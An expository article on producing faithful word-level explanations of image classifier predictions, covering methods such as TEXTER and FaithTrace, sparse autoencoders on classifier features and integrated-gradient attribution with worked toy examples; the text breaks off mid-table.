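# Textual explanations of image classifiers with sparse autoencoders, and their faithfulness to the neurons that drive a decision

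## What it means to explain a classifier's prediction in words

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" or "goldfish". It learns from labelled pictures alone. It outputs a score for each class but cannot explain the scores in words. A textual explanation is a word, phrase or sentence stating which visual evidence led the classifier to a particular prediction. People want such explanations to check whether a classifier relies on sensible evidence and to find out what went wrong when it makes a mistake.

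Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, give an example of the difficulty. A classifier labels a photograph "cat". An older method, Text-To-Concept, explains the prediction with the word "cushions". TEXTER, the method the paper introduces, answers "whisker spots". The photograph does show cushions, and they fill a good part of it, so "cushions" is a fair description. But Text-To-Concept compares the classifier's features for the whole image with a list of phrases and returns the closest ones, and the cat score plays no part in that comparison. TEXTER first finds the internal units that raised the cat score and only then looks for words. That is why "whisker spots" is a candidate for the reason and "cushions" could be one only by luck. (A classifier might really depend on cushions, if most of the cats in its training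 pictures sat on sofas. To find that out, one would still have to look at the score.)

### Inside the classifier

Classifiers of this kind are neural networks. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer is a group of neurons that take the same inputs, and a network is a stack of layers, each taking the output of the one below.

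For the purpose of explanation it helps to cut the stack in two. Everything below the last layer is the encoder $f$, which turns an image $x$ into a feature vector $z = f(x)$, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. The last layer is the head $g$. For each class $c$ it has one weight per entry of the feature vector, and it computes the class logit

$$y_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c,$$

a weighted sum plus a constant. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. A classifier for ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which most of this work runs, produces 1,000 logits per image, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities.

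Two encoder designs matter here, the convolutional network and the vision transformer. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, using the same weights at every position, so each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Averaging each final map gives one number per filter, and these numbers form the feature vector. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one more vector, the class token, which belongs to no patch. In every layer, an operation called attention mixes information among all these vectors, and in many transformers the final class token is the feature vector. In *Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations*, Sammani and Deligiannis (2025) applied one explanation method to 38 classifiers of both designs. This was possible because all of them end in a feature vector and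 a head.

Transformers tend to spread one visual property over many neurons, so a single neuron is hard to name. Researchers therefore often insert a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the feature vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Here, "unit" means either a neuron or a learned direction.

### CLIP and cosine similarity

A feature vector contains only numbers, so describing it in words requires a second model. The usual choice is CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs lie in a shared space, and it was trained to predict which images and text snippets belong together. It can therefore classify images without any labelled examples by encoding each class name as text and picking the name that best fits the image.

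The measure of fit is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

Suppose an image has the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5. A text with the vector (6, 8) has a cosine similarity of (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1 with the image, because the two vectors point the same way, even though the text's vector is twice as long. A text with the vector (4, 3) scores (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and one with the vector (4, −3) scores (12 − 12) / (5 × 5) = 0, which means no match. CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

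A classifier's feature vectors lie in a different space from CLIP's. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, map them into CLIP's space with an aligner, a learned linear map with an offset, and most later methods use one too. Any phrase can then be scored by its similarity to the features. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, point out that in both Text-To-Concept and TEXTER, their own earlier method, a phrase can match the image closely even when the thing it describes has no effect on the prediction. Their newer method, FaithTrace, ranks phrases by their effect on the class logit.

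### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard vocabulary. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. The paper is about language models, but the definitions also apply to image classifiers.

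In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) found that equally fluent explanations can differ in faithfulness. They explained the predictions of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, with an image captioning system and with their own pipeline, which picks out the most influential neurons, takes a short description of the pattern each one detects and has a language model write these up as text. Ten annotators rated the two equally fluent, at 4.17 out of 5. Annotators then read the explanations and chose, from a list of neurons with descriptions, up to five that seemed to matter most. Switching those neurons off changed the prediction in 66% of cases when the annotators had read the pipeline's text, and in 20% when they had read the captions.

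The comparison somewhat favours the pipeline, because its text was based on the same neuron descriptions that appeared on the list. The annotators also rated the captions less convincing (2.08 against 3.07), but they could not have told from the captions' fluency how little the captions had to do with the network.

The reverse also happens. For one goldfish photograph, Yamauchi and colleagues found that "glass aquarium", which describes the background, had a large effect on the logit, while plausible phrases from the older methods had little. A person asked to justify the label "goldfish" would point to the fish. The effects were measured with FaithTrace's own measure, but the case shows why a reader's sense of what ought to matter is a poor guide to what affects the prediction.

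Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that people should not judge faithfulness by looking at explanations, because if they already knew how the model worked they would not need one. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would warn them of bad predictions, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. A faithful explanation also differs from a sound argument for the right answer, and *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning against confusing the two. Whisker spots are good grounds for saying "cat" whether or not a given classifier uses them, so even TEXTER's answer needs to be tested.

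Complete faithfulness is probably impossible. An explanation short enough to read leaves out most of the computation, and for some inputs the omission will matter. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, where the degree may vary with the model, the task and the input.

### Removing evidence, adding evidence

The usual tests of an explanation intervene on the classifier. If a phrase names something the prediction depended on, removing it should lower the class score (a deletion test), and adding it where it was missing should raise the score (an insertion test). Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, use insertion to test whether the named evidence is sufficient for the prediction and deletion to test whether it is necessary.

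Methods differ in how they "take away" what a phrase describes. Some blank out the pixels the phrase refers to, some remove a component from the feature vector, and others push the vector in the direction opposite to the phrase. Blanking out pixels is the easiest to picture but coarse. Yamauchi and colleagues point out that "snake body" and "scaly texture" cover nearly the same pixels, so masking them cannot show which of the two mattered.

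There is also an ambiguity in the word "matter". A unit's contribution is how much it added to the score on this image. Sensitivity is how much the score would change if the features moved a little in some direction. Take a toy classifier with two units, one for whiskers and one for pointed ears, and a photograph of a cat in a woolly hat:

| Unit | Activity on this image | Weight for "cat" | Contribution | Change in logit if activity rises by 0.1 |
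|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Pointed ears | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The whiskers account for the entire cat logit of 10. The hat covers the ears, so the ear unit is already at zero and deleting it would change nothing. Yet the logit is more sensitive to ears than to whiskers. The whiskers therefore explain why the classifier predicted "cat", though pointed ears are what would raise its confidence. TEXTER selects units by contribution and FaithTrace ranks phrases by sensitivity, so the two methods can disagree about an image without either being wrong.

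### Where the words can come from

The simplest way to get an explanation in words is to give the photograph and the classifier's label to a general vision-language model, a system that takes pictures and text and writes text, and ask it for a reason. The model has no access to the classifier's internals, so it cannot distinguish between two classifiers that gave the photograph the same label, even if one relied on whiskers and the other on cushions. Its caption is therefore evidence only about the picture. Vision-language models do not dependably explain even their own answers. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025) edited images to alter the things that the models' explanations cited, and found substantial gaps between explanation and behaviour across 120 examples.

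A second approach trains a text generator on rationales that people have written for labelled images. Sammani and Deligiannis object that the output then reflects what the annotators wanted to read. The problem is clearest when the classifier is wrong. In their opening example, a classifier mistakes a leatherback turtle for a volcano, and their method, which uses no rationales, attributes the error to a bright red glow in the picture. An annotator explaining why the picture shows a turtle would have no reason to mention lava. Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026), in *WeNLEX*, add that a complete training set would need a rationale for every combination of right and wrong predictions, and that these combinations differ between classifiers.

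Some recent systems still use human-written text but add a training condition that ties it to the classifier. WeNLEX, which explains chest X-ray diagnoses, turns each explanation back into an image and requires the classifier's features for that image to resemble those for the original image. *CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) trains a copy of the classifier's head to run on the explanation, and requires that swapping activations between two inputs has the same effect on the copy as on the original head. Without a condition like these, a generator trained on human-written text produces what people tend to say about images with a given label.

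Concept bottleneck models compute their predictions from named concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), one network predicts concepts such as bone spurs from an X-ray, and another predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. The explanation is therefore a step in computing the answer, but it can still mislead. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes leakage, in which the concept scores carry information about the answer that the concept labels do not contain, so a score called "bone spurs" may reflect more than bone spurs. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that a concept layer can be unfaithful even without leakage. Akash and colleagues describe a more basic obstacle for someone who already has a classifier in use. A bottleneck replaces the classifier's head with a new one, so it explains a different model and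 provides at best indirect evidence about the original.

Zero-shot methods leave the classifier unchanged and need no example explanations. They include Text-To-Concept, TEXTER, FaithTrace and the method of Sammani and Deligiannis. Language-Anchored Decomposition, by Akash and colleagues, also keeps the classifier frozen and needs no human annotation; it decomposes the encoder's activations into concepts that are named from the start. Because these methods work on the classifier's own features, they can support statements about the original classifier, which captions cannot. The strength of those statements depends on which part of the features a method translates and how it picks the words. The word "cushions" also came from a zero-shot method. Yamauchi and colleagues concede that even a phrase from TEXTER may be semantically apt without reflecting the evidence the model used.

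TEXTER goes through the most stages of any of these methods. FaithTrace leaves out the autoencoder and the synthetic picture and scores phrases directly. With testing and use added at the end, the full procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's feature vectors (optional for convolutional networks).
2. Find the units that contributed most to the logit of the predicted class.
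3. Optimise a synthetic picture, the concept image, that activates those units.
4. Map the classifier's features for the concept image into CLIP's space and take the closest phrases from a list of candidates.
5. Test whether the phrases are faithful, by insertion and deletion or by their effect on the logit.
6. Use the phrases to look for errors and shortcuts in the classifier.

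## Training a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's features

A short phrase can describe a unit well only if the unit stands for one concept, and many neurons stand for several. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron in CLIP's image encoder that becomes active for both cellphones and rulers. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. If a polysemantic neuron raised the score for "cat", the word "ruler" might correctly describe some of what activates it and still have nothing to do with the cat.

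### Why one neuron can carry several meanings

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a network represents more properties than it has neurons, by giving each property a direction in the feature space instead of a neuron of its own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, express the hypothesis as

$$z = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j d_j,$$

where $z$ contains $n$ numbers, $d_j$ is the direction for property $j$, and $m$ is much larger than $n$. The coefficients $a_j$ are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero for any one input.

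For example, two neurons can represent three properties using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which point to the corners of a triangle. An image with only the second property produces the values (−0.5, 0.87), which together identify that property. The first neuron's value is not enough, because it would also be −0.5 for the third property. If all three properties occur at once, the directions add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works only when few properties are present at a time.

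Citing earlier studies, Yamauchi and colleagues say transformers are more difficult because they recognise objects more compositionally than convolutional networks do, which leaves the properties entangled. They did not test this explanation, but they found a sparse autoencoder (SAE) crucial when running TEXTER on transformers.

### The TopK autoencoder

An SAE is a way of recovering the directions from examples. TEXTER uses the TopK version, in which an encoder turns the feature vector into a longer code $a$ and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the vector:

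$$a = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(z - b)\big), \qquad \hat z = W_{\text{dec}}\,a.$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset $b$ and computes one score per unit. TopK keeps the $K$ largest scores and sets the others to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one learned direction, so $\hat z$ is a sum of $K$ directions, each multiplied by its score. Training uses no labels or text, and adjusts the two matrices and the offset until the reconstruction loss $\|z - \hat z\|^2$ is small across many images.

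(Yamauchi and colleagues describe the rule in two ways. Their main text keeps the largest entries and their appendix the entries with the largest magnitudes. A score of −9 would drop out under the main text's rule and survive under the appendix's.)

For example, an SAE with four directions, $K = 1$ and an offset of zero might receive the feature vector (2, 4). To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the encoder scores each direction by its dot product with the vector.

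| Direction | Score | Code after TopK |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0 |

The SAE's reconstruction is 4.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.64, 3.52), which leaves an error of (−0.64, 0.48). The squared length of the error is 0.64, about 3% of the original vector's squared length of 20.

A classifier may depend on the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Suppose a class has weights (−8, 6). Its logit is −16 + 24 = 8 on the original vector (2, 4), but −21.12 + 21.12 = 0 on the reconstruction (2.64, 3.52), because the score came entirely from the small component that the SAE dropped. This matters for TEXTER because it computes the class score from the decoder's output when identifying important units. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*,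 avoid the problem by storing the reconstruction error and adding it back after they change a unit, so that only the deliberate change can affect the output.

### Choices in training

In a transformer, an SAE can be trained on the class token or on the patch vectors. The head usually computes the class scores from the class token, so an SAE trained on that token sits directly before the scores. Pach and colleagues used class tokens for their main comparisons. Patch vectors show where in the image a unit fires. Stevens and colleagues trained on them, as did Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, whose test of interpretability depends on locating each unit's activity. However, if the head doesn't use the patch vectors directly, a patch unit is one step further from the decision.

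The dictionary size is the number of units, and researchers often give it as a multiple of the vector's length. A larger dictionary leaves room for finer distinctions, but it can also split one concept among several units. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "striped belly", which might become one unit for stripes and another for the belly region. The opposite failure can also occur, where two concepts that tend to appear together merge into one unit.

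How many units may be active at once depends on $K$ or on whatever other rule enforces sparsity. The oldest rule in this line of work replaces negative scores with zero (the ReLU function) and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\|z - \hat z\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |a_j|.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active units and a worse reconstruction, but nobody can tell in advance how many units a given $\lambda$ will leave active. TopK fixes the number directly. However, some units may never rank high enough to be active, so Chiaburu and colleagues added a second loss term to revive these dead units. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of images, so a complicated image can use more units than a plain one.

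A Matryoshka SAE arranges its units in nested groups and computes the reconstruction loss several times, using only the first few units, then a larger group, and finally all of them. The early units have to give a rough reconstruction by themselves, so they tend to learn broad concepts, and later units add detail. When Pach and colleagues trained one on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, the average monosemanticity score rose from 0.06 in the first group, which had three units, to 0.24 in the last.

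Matching pursuit chooses units one after another. It picks the direction that fits best, subtracts its share from the vector, and looks for the best fit to what remains. In the toy case, the remainder after the first step is (−0.64, 0.48), which is exactly 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6), so a second step completes the reconstruction. TopK with $K = 2$ would instead take the two highest original scores, 4.4 and 4. Those directions overlap, and the result, (2.64, 7.52), is much worse than with one unit. (A trained TopK encoder can learn to avoid much of this double counting, since its weights need not equal the decoder's.)

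For TEXTER, Yamauchi and colleagues used eight times as many units as the feature vector has entries and kept 10% of them active. They trained on the same images as the classifier for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, with a learning rate of 0.0005 and batches of 1,024. A feature vector of 768 numbers gives 6,144 units, of which about 614 are active. Although 90% of the code is zero, it has nearly as many active numbers as the original vector has entries.

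| SAE | Trained on | Numbers per vector | Units | Active per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yamauchi and colleagues, TopK | feature vector | 768 | 6,144 | about 614 |
| Pach and colleagues, last layer of CLIP | class token | 768 | 768 to 49,152 | about 20 |
| Chiaburu and colleagues, ReLU | patches | 384 or 768 | 12,288 | about 6,150 |
| Chiaburu and colleagues, TopK | patches | 384 or 768 | 12,288 | about 2,450 |
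| Chiaburu and colleagues, matching pursuit | patches | 384 or 768 | 12,288 | about 100 |

The number of active units, shown in the last column, affects how strongly a good reconstruction suggests that the SAE has found directions that recur in the data. Any 768 independent directions can reproduce a vector of 768 numbers exactly, whatever they mean. With freely chosen coefficients, 614 random directions would on average account for 614/768, or 80%, of the vector's squared length, while 20 would account for less than 3%. To reconstruct the vector well, an SAE with 20 active units therefore has to find recurring directions. This is much less necessary with 614 active units, and almost unnecessary with 2,450.

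### Whether a unit's images belong together

The simplest check is to look at the images on which a unit fires most strongly. Stevens and colleagues did this for SAEs trained on CLIP and on DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels or text. One CLIP unit fired on images of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest DINOv2 unit they found also fired on Brazilian pictures, but among ImageNet images it fired most strongly on lamps. These are striking, hand-picked examples, and they don't show what the other 24,000 or so units in each SAE respond to.

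Pach and colleagues quantify the same idea. They pass a large set of images through a separate encoder, DINOv2 in the main experiments, and compute the cosine similarity between every pair of embeddings. A unit's monosemanticity score is the average of these similarities, with more weight on pairs where the unit fires strongly on both images. A score near 1 means the images that strongly activate the unit are nearly alike.

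In the last layer of CLIP, the best neuron scored 0.01, while the best SAE units scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the type and size of the SAE. Extra units alone don't explain the gain, because in a Matryoshka SAE with no more units than the layer had neurons, about 90% of the units still scored higher than the neurons. Average scores were much lower than the best ones. For Matryoshka SAEs on that layer, the average peaked at 0.23 with four times as many units as neurons and fell to 0.13 with 64 times as many. Stricter sparsity made the units purer but the reconstruction worse. With one active unit, the average score was 0.37 and the SAE reproduced 31% of the variance. With 50 active units, the average score fell to 0.07 and the SAE reproduced 75% of the variance.

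To check the score against human judgement, the team showed people two grids, each with the 16 images that most strongly activated one unit, and asked "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Seventy-one people judged 1,000 pairs of grids, and the team took the majority of three answers per pair. The majority agreed with the score on 79% of pairs. Agreement was only 56% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 93% when they differed by more than 0.8. The score therefore tracks what people see as a coherent set of pictures. But a coherent set can still be hard to name correctly (sixteen koala pictures may share a face, a pose or a eucalyptus tree), and the 16 strongest images give little information about the many that activate a unit weakly.

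### Whether a description predicts the unit's activity

Chiaburu and colleagues ask more of a unit. If it has a clear meaning, someone who reads a description of that meaning should be able to predict where the unit will fire. Researchers had already used this test on language models, with one model writing the description and another making the predictions. The team adapted it to images as follows:

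1. Train an SAE on the patch vectors of an image encoder.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, describe the textures, shapes and colours in each of the 16 squares.
3. For one unit, take the ten images on which it is most active. Give a language model the captions from five of them, together with the unit's activity in each square on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the active squares have in common.
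4. Give a language model this explanation and the captions from the other five images and five random ones, and have it predict the activity in all 160 squares.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the actual activity. The average over units is the autointerpretability score.

The model's explanation for one unit was that the unit responds to green vegetation, especially the textures, veins and shapes of leaves and grass. Predictions based on this explanation had a correlation of 0.76 with the unit's real activity. Shuffling the captions as a control lowered the average score from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the method draws on the content of the images.

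They ran the test on three encoders (DINOv2, a standard vision transformer and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP) and three datasets: photographs of birds from CUB-200, 100 classes of ImageNet, and Caltech 101. With three types of SAE, this made 27 combinations. Reconstruction was good in all of them, with $R^2$, the share of variance reproduced, between 0.89 and 0.99. Interpretability was not:

| SAE type | Autointerpretability score, lowest to highest |
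|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.28 to 0.43 |

TopK, the type of SAE that TEXTER uses, came last for every encoder and dataset. Matching pursuit came first in six of the nine cases with only 100 active units. The ReLU SAE did somewhat better than raw neurons. On the final layer of DINOv2 with the bird photographs, its units scored 0.35 and the neurons 0.28.

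A meaningful unit can still score low. The captions lose visual detail, so a unit that responds consistently to a fine texture would score badly if LLaVA never mentions that texture. The choice of units may also lower the scores. After removing units that rarely fired, the team kept the 200 with the highest average activity over all images. This favours units active on nearly every image, so a unit for whisker spots might be left out.

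The team also compared several measures researchers use to judge SAEs, which did not correlate as expected. Theory suggests that a good SAE has sparse codes and directions that overlap little. Across the 27 combinations, sparser codes came with more overlap, measured by the most similar pair of directions in each SAE. Autointerpretability did not correlate strongly with any other measure, including monosemanticity.

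The monosemanticity result may be partly an artefact of how the score is calculated. Both Pach and colleagues and Chiaburu and colleagues print a formula that divides by the number of image pairs instead of their total weight. Under that formula, a unit that fires at full strength on 100 nearly identical images out of 10,000 would score about 0.0001. Pach and colleagues report scores of 1.00 for sparse units, which this formula could not produce, so they probably used a true weighted average. Chiaburu and colleagues report scores from 0.0004 to 0.106. For every encoder and dataset, their SAE with the largest number of active units scores highest and the one with the smallest number scores lowest, so their scores seem to measure largely how often a unit fires.

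In their small user study, 16 people with usable answers looked at two matching-pursuit units, one for branches and one for water, wrote down what each unit responded to, and predicted its activity on new images as low, medium or high. Over the 14 images on which the unit was active, the correlation between the language model's success and the participants' success on each image was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model predicted better than the average participant on both units. This is some support for using a model in place of people, but both units had an obvious meaning, so the study cannot show whether the same holds for obscure ones.

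### Comparison with random and untrained autoencoders

A high score means little if an SAE that has learned nothing useful can also reach it. Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100-dimensional space, combined about 20 of them to make each data point, and trained four types of SAE with the correct number of units and the correct sparsity. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but the other three types recovered almost none while still reproducing about two thirds of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in real data, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variance but missed the rare directions. TopK recovered 43% of all directions, and the others recovered 7–9%.

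The second experiment used language models. The team trained ordinary SAEs and compared them with versions in which part of the network stayed at its random starting values. In one version the decoder's directions were fixed, in another the encoder was fixed, and in a "soft-frozen" version each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. On the model Gemma-2-2B, the best of these versions came close to a fully trained BatchTopK SAE on each measure:

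| Measure | Fully trained | Best partly random version |
|---|---|---|
| Variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability by automatic description | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Predicting a concept from a single unit | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures are strong evidence against treating such scores as proof that an SAE has found the network's own concepts, but they do not show that training achieves nothing. Three of the four best results come from the soft-frozen version, whose directions are not very random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its start can still turn far enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with some meaningful direction, which is high in a space of 2,304 dimensions. With the decoder completely fixed, the share of variance reproduced fell to 0.57 at best. In repeated runs on two language models, the fully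 trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on predicting concepts and in 20 of 30 on changing facts. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than a verdict on SAEs.

For images, they offer only a visual comparison on four layers of CLIP. Some trained units looked clearer than random ones, but many were ambiguous.

Klotz and colleagues provide the missing measurements for vision. They start from human labels on images, such as the colour and pattern of a bird's parts in CUB-200 or the objects in a scene in COCO. For each label, they look for the unit, or combination of up to three units, whose activity best matches it. A unit could still match a label well by responding to the background, so they also use an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect. In one pair a bird's plain breast becomes spotted,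 and in another an umbrella disappears from a street. If the matched units encode the property, they should switch on when it appears and off when it disappears. The perturbation score measures how reliably they do so, and is zero if they do not respond.

Only the trained SAEs passed this test. With random weights or random activations, the perturbation score fell almost to zero on both datasets, and the match with human labels dropped clearly. The monosemanticity score of Pach and colleagues, averaged over all units, hardly changed, but they designed it for single units, so averaging it is not quite a fair use. In vision, training therefore does produce units that respond to the right change in a picture, although one popular score barely reflects the difference.

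The same experiments are evidence against using very large dictionaries. Klotz and colleagues tried sizes from 128 to 4,096 units on CLIP, with 32 active per image for most SAE types. For TopK SAEs on the bird images, the match with human labels improved up to 2,048 units, but the perturbation score peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. Larger dictionaries contained more units that happened to correlate with a label without encoding it. On COCO, the perturbation score also declined at the larger sizes for every type except Matryoshka. No SAE matched the labels as well as a simple classifier trained on the same vectors with those labels, so the SAEs do not isolate everything CLIP encodes about the birds in separate units.

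The favourable studies show that SAE units are often more coherent than neurons, and the critical ones show that neither good reconstruction nor a gallery of tidy images establishes what a unit means. There is little evidence on settings like TEXTER's, and it is not encouraging. TEXTER's dictionary of 6,144 units is larger than any that Klotz and colleagues tested. The nearest case in the experiments of Chiaburu and colleagues is a TopK SAE on a standard vision transformer, which scored between 0.02 and 0.05, although they trained it on patches and left four times as many units active. An obvious variation would be to keep 20 or 30 units active instead of 614, but this would increase the reconstruction error and might discard something that the class score depends on.

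## Finding the units that drive one prediction

When the feature vector has 768 numbers, about 614 units in TEXTER's SAE are active on each image, but the explanation uses only six of them. Yamauchi and colleagues choose the six by estimating how much each unit contributed to the logit of the predicted class. Later stages cannot correct a mistake in this choice, because TEXTER builds both its picture and its words from these six units.

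### Integrated gradients

The estimate uses integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The gradient of the logit with respect to a unit is the rate at which the logit changes as the unit's activity changes. This rate can vary with the level of activity, so the method averages it along a straight path from a baseline to the actual image. It then multiplies the average by the distance the unit has moved:

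$$s_j = (a_j - a'_j)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\partial F_c}{\partial a_j}\Big(a' + \tfrac{m}{M}(a - a')\Big).$$

The vector $a$ lists the activities of the units on the image, $a'$ lists their baseline values, and $F_c$ computes the logit of class $c$ from the units' activities. Yamauchi and colleagues set the baseline to zero, use $M = 100$ steps and keep the six units with the highest scores. With enough steps, the scores of all units add up to the difference between the logits on the image and at the baseline, a property called completeness in the 2017 paper.

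The formula becomes much simpler when the units feed a linear head, as the entries of the feature vector do. The gradient is then the class weight at every point of the path, so the 100 steps return the same number 100 times and $s_j = z_j w_{c,j}$, activity times weight. For SAE features, TEXTER places the decoder in front of the head. Each feature $j$ adds $a_j d_j$ to the reconstruction, where $d_j$ is its decoder direction, and its score is

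$$s_j = a_j\,(w_c \cdot d_j).$$

The dot product is the feature's effect on the logit per unit of activity. The averaging matters only for units in earlier layers, which the TEXTER paper's general definition also covers.

These scores explain the logit of the SAE's reconstruction $\hat z$, which can differ from the classifier's own logit:

$$y_c = b_c + \sum_j s_j + w_c \cdot (z - \hat z).$$

TEXTER ignores the last term. In the toy case from the previous section, that term was the entire logit, so no choice of units could have found the evidence. Real cases should be less extreme, but computing the term takes only one dot product. If it is larger than the sixth unit's contribution, the explanation leaves out something more important than something it includes.

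### Activity, sensitivity and contribution

Suppose a classifier predicts "barn swallow" for a photograph in which leaves hide the bird's tail, and an SAE has four features with clear meanings:

| SAE feature | Activity | Effect per unit of activity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Bare branch | 2 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Forked tail | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Red throat | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

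The feathers are the most active feature and also contribute the most. The logit is most sensitive to the forked tail, which contributes nothing because it is not visible. If we keep two features instead of one, each ranking gives a different pair. The two most active features are the feathers and the branch, although the branch lowered the score. The logit is most sensitive to the forked tail and the red throat. The feathers and the red throat contribute the most, and they are the only features that raised the score on this image.

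In FaithTrace, Yamauchi and colleagues use the gradient without multiplying it by activity. With a linear head, this gradient is the list of class weights, which is the same for every image. Any difference between two images must therefore come from the directions that FaithTrace assigns to the phrases.

In a transformer, a neuron can also contribute positively to a class when its activation and class weight are both negative, because the entries of the class token can have either sign. For example, a neuron at −2 with a class weight of −1 contributes +2. But TEXTER's next step searches for an image that makes the selected units as active as possible, and raising this neuron's activation would lower the class score. A ResNet does not have this problem because its final features are averages of non-negative numbers.

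### Logit or margin

A classifier predicts the class with the highest logit, so a large contribution to one logit does not always help decide the prediction. For example, feathers may raise the logits of all bird classes by about the same amount, which helps rule out cars and dogs but does not help identify which bird is in the picture.

The margin is the logit of the predicted class minus that of the runner-up, $r$. With a linear head, each feature's contribution to the margin is $a_j\,(w_c - w_r) \cdot d_j$. Suppose the runner-up is "house martin", with effects per unit of activity of 0.5, −0.5, 0.8 and 0.1:

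| SAE feature | Contribution to "barn swallow" | Contribution to "house martin" | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Bare branch | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0.2 |
| Forked tail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red throat | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Total | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The feathers, which ranked first before, now contribute nothing to the swallow's lead over the martin, and the red throat accounts for most of it. The branch now counts slightly in favour of the swallow because it lowers the martin's score more than the swallow's.

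TEXTER ranks units by the logit, so it could return "feathers" here. That would correctly explain the score, but not why the classifier preferred a swallow to a martin. The margin's weakness is that it depends on the rival class. If the rival is a close relative, the ranking leaves out everything the two classes share, including the evidence that the picture shows a bird. A small change to the image can also change the runner-up, and therefore the explanation. The margin is better for explaining a confusion between two particular classes, and the logit is better for checking whether the classifier relied on the animal or its surroundings.

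### Other ways to score a unit

When the head is linear and the baseline is zero, most of the usual methods give the same answer. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) proves that, in the layer before the head, integrated gradients, gradient times activation and two methods that remove units are all optimal on the same insertion, deletion and fidelity measures.

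The methods give different results in earlier layers, where the rest of the network is not linear. For example, if two units both have an activity of 1 and the logit is $10 \times \min(1, a_1 + a_2)$, either unit alone is enough for the full logit of 10.

| Method | What it computes | Score of the first unit |
|---|---|---|
| Activation alone | Activity, whatever the class | 1 |
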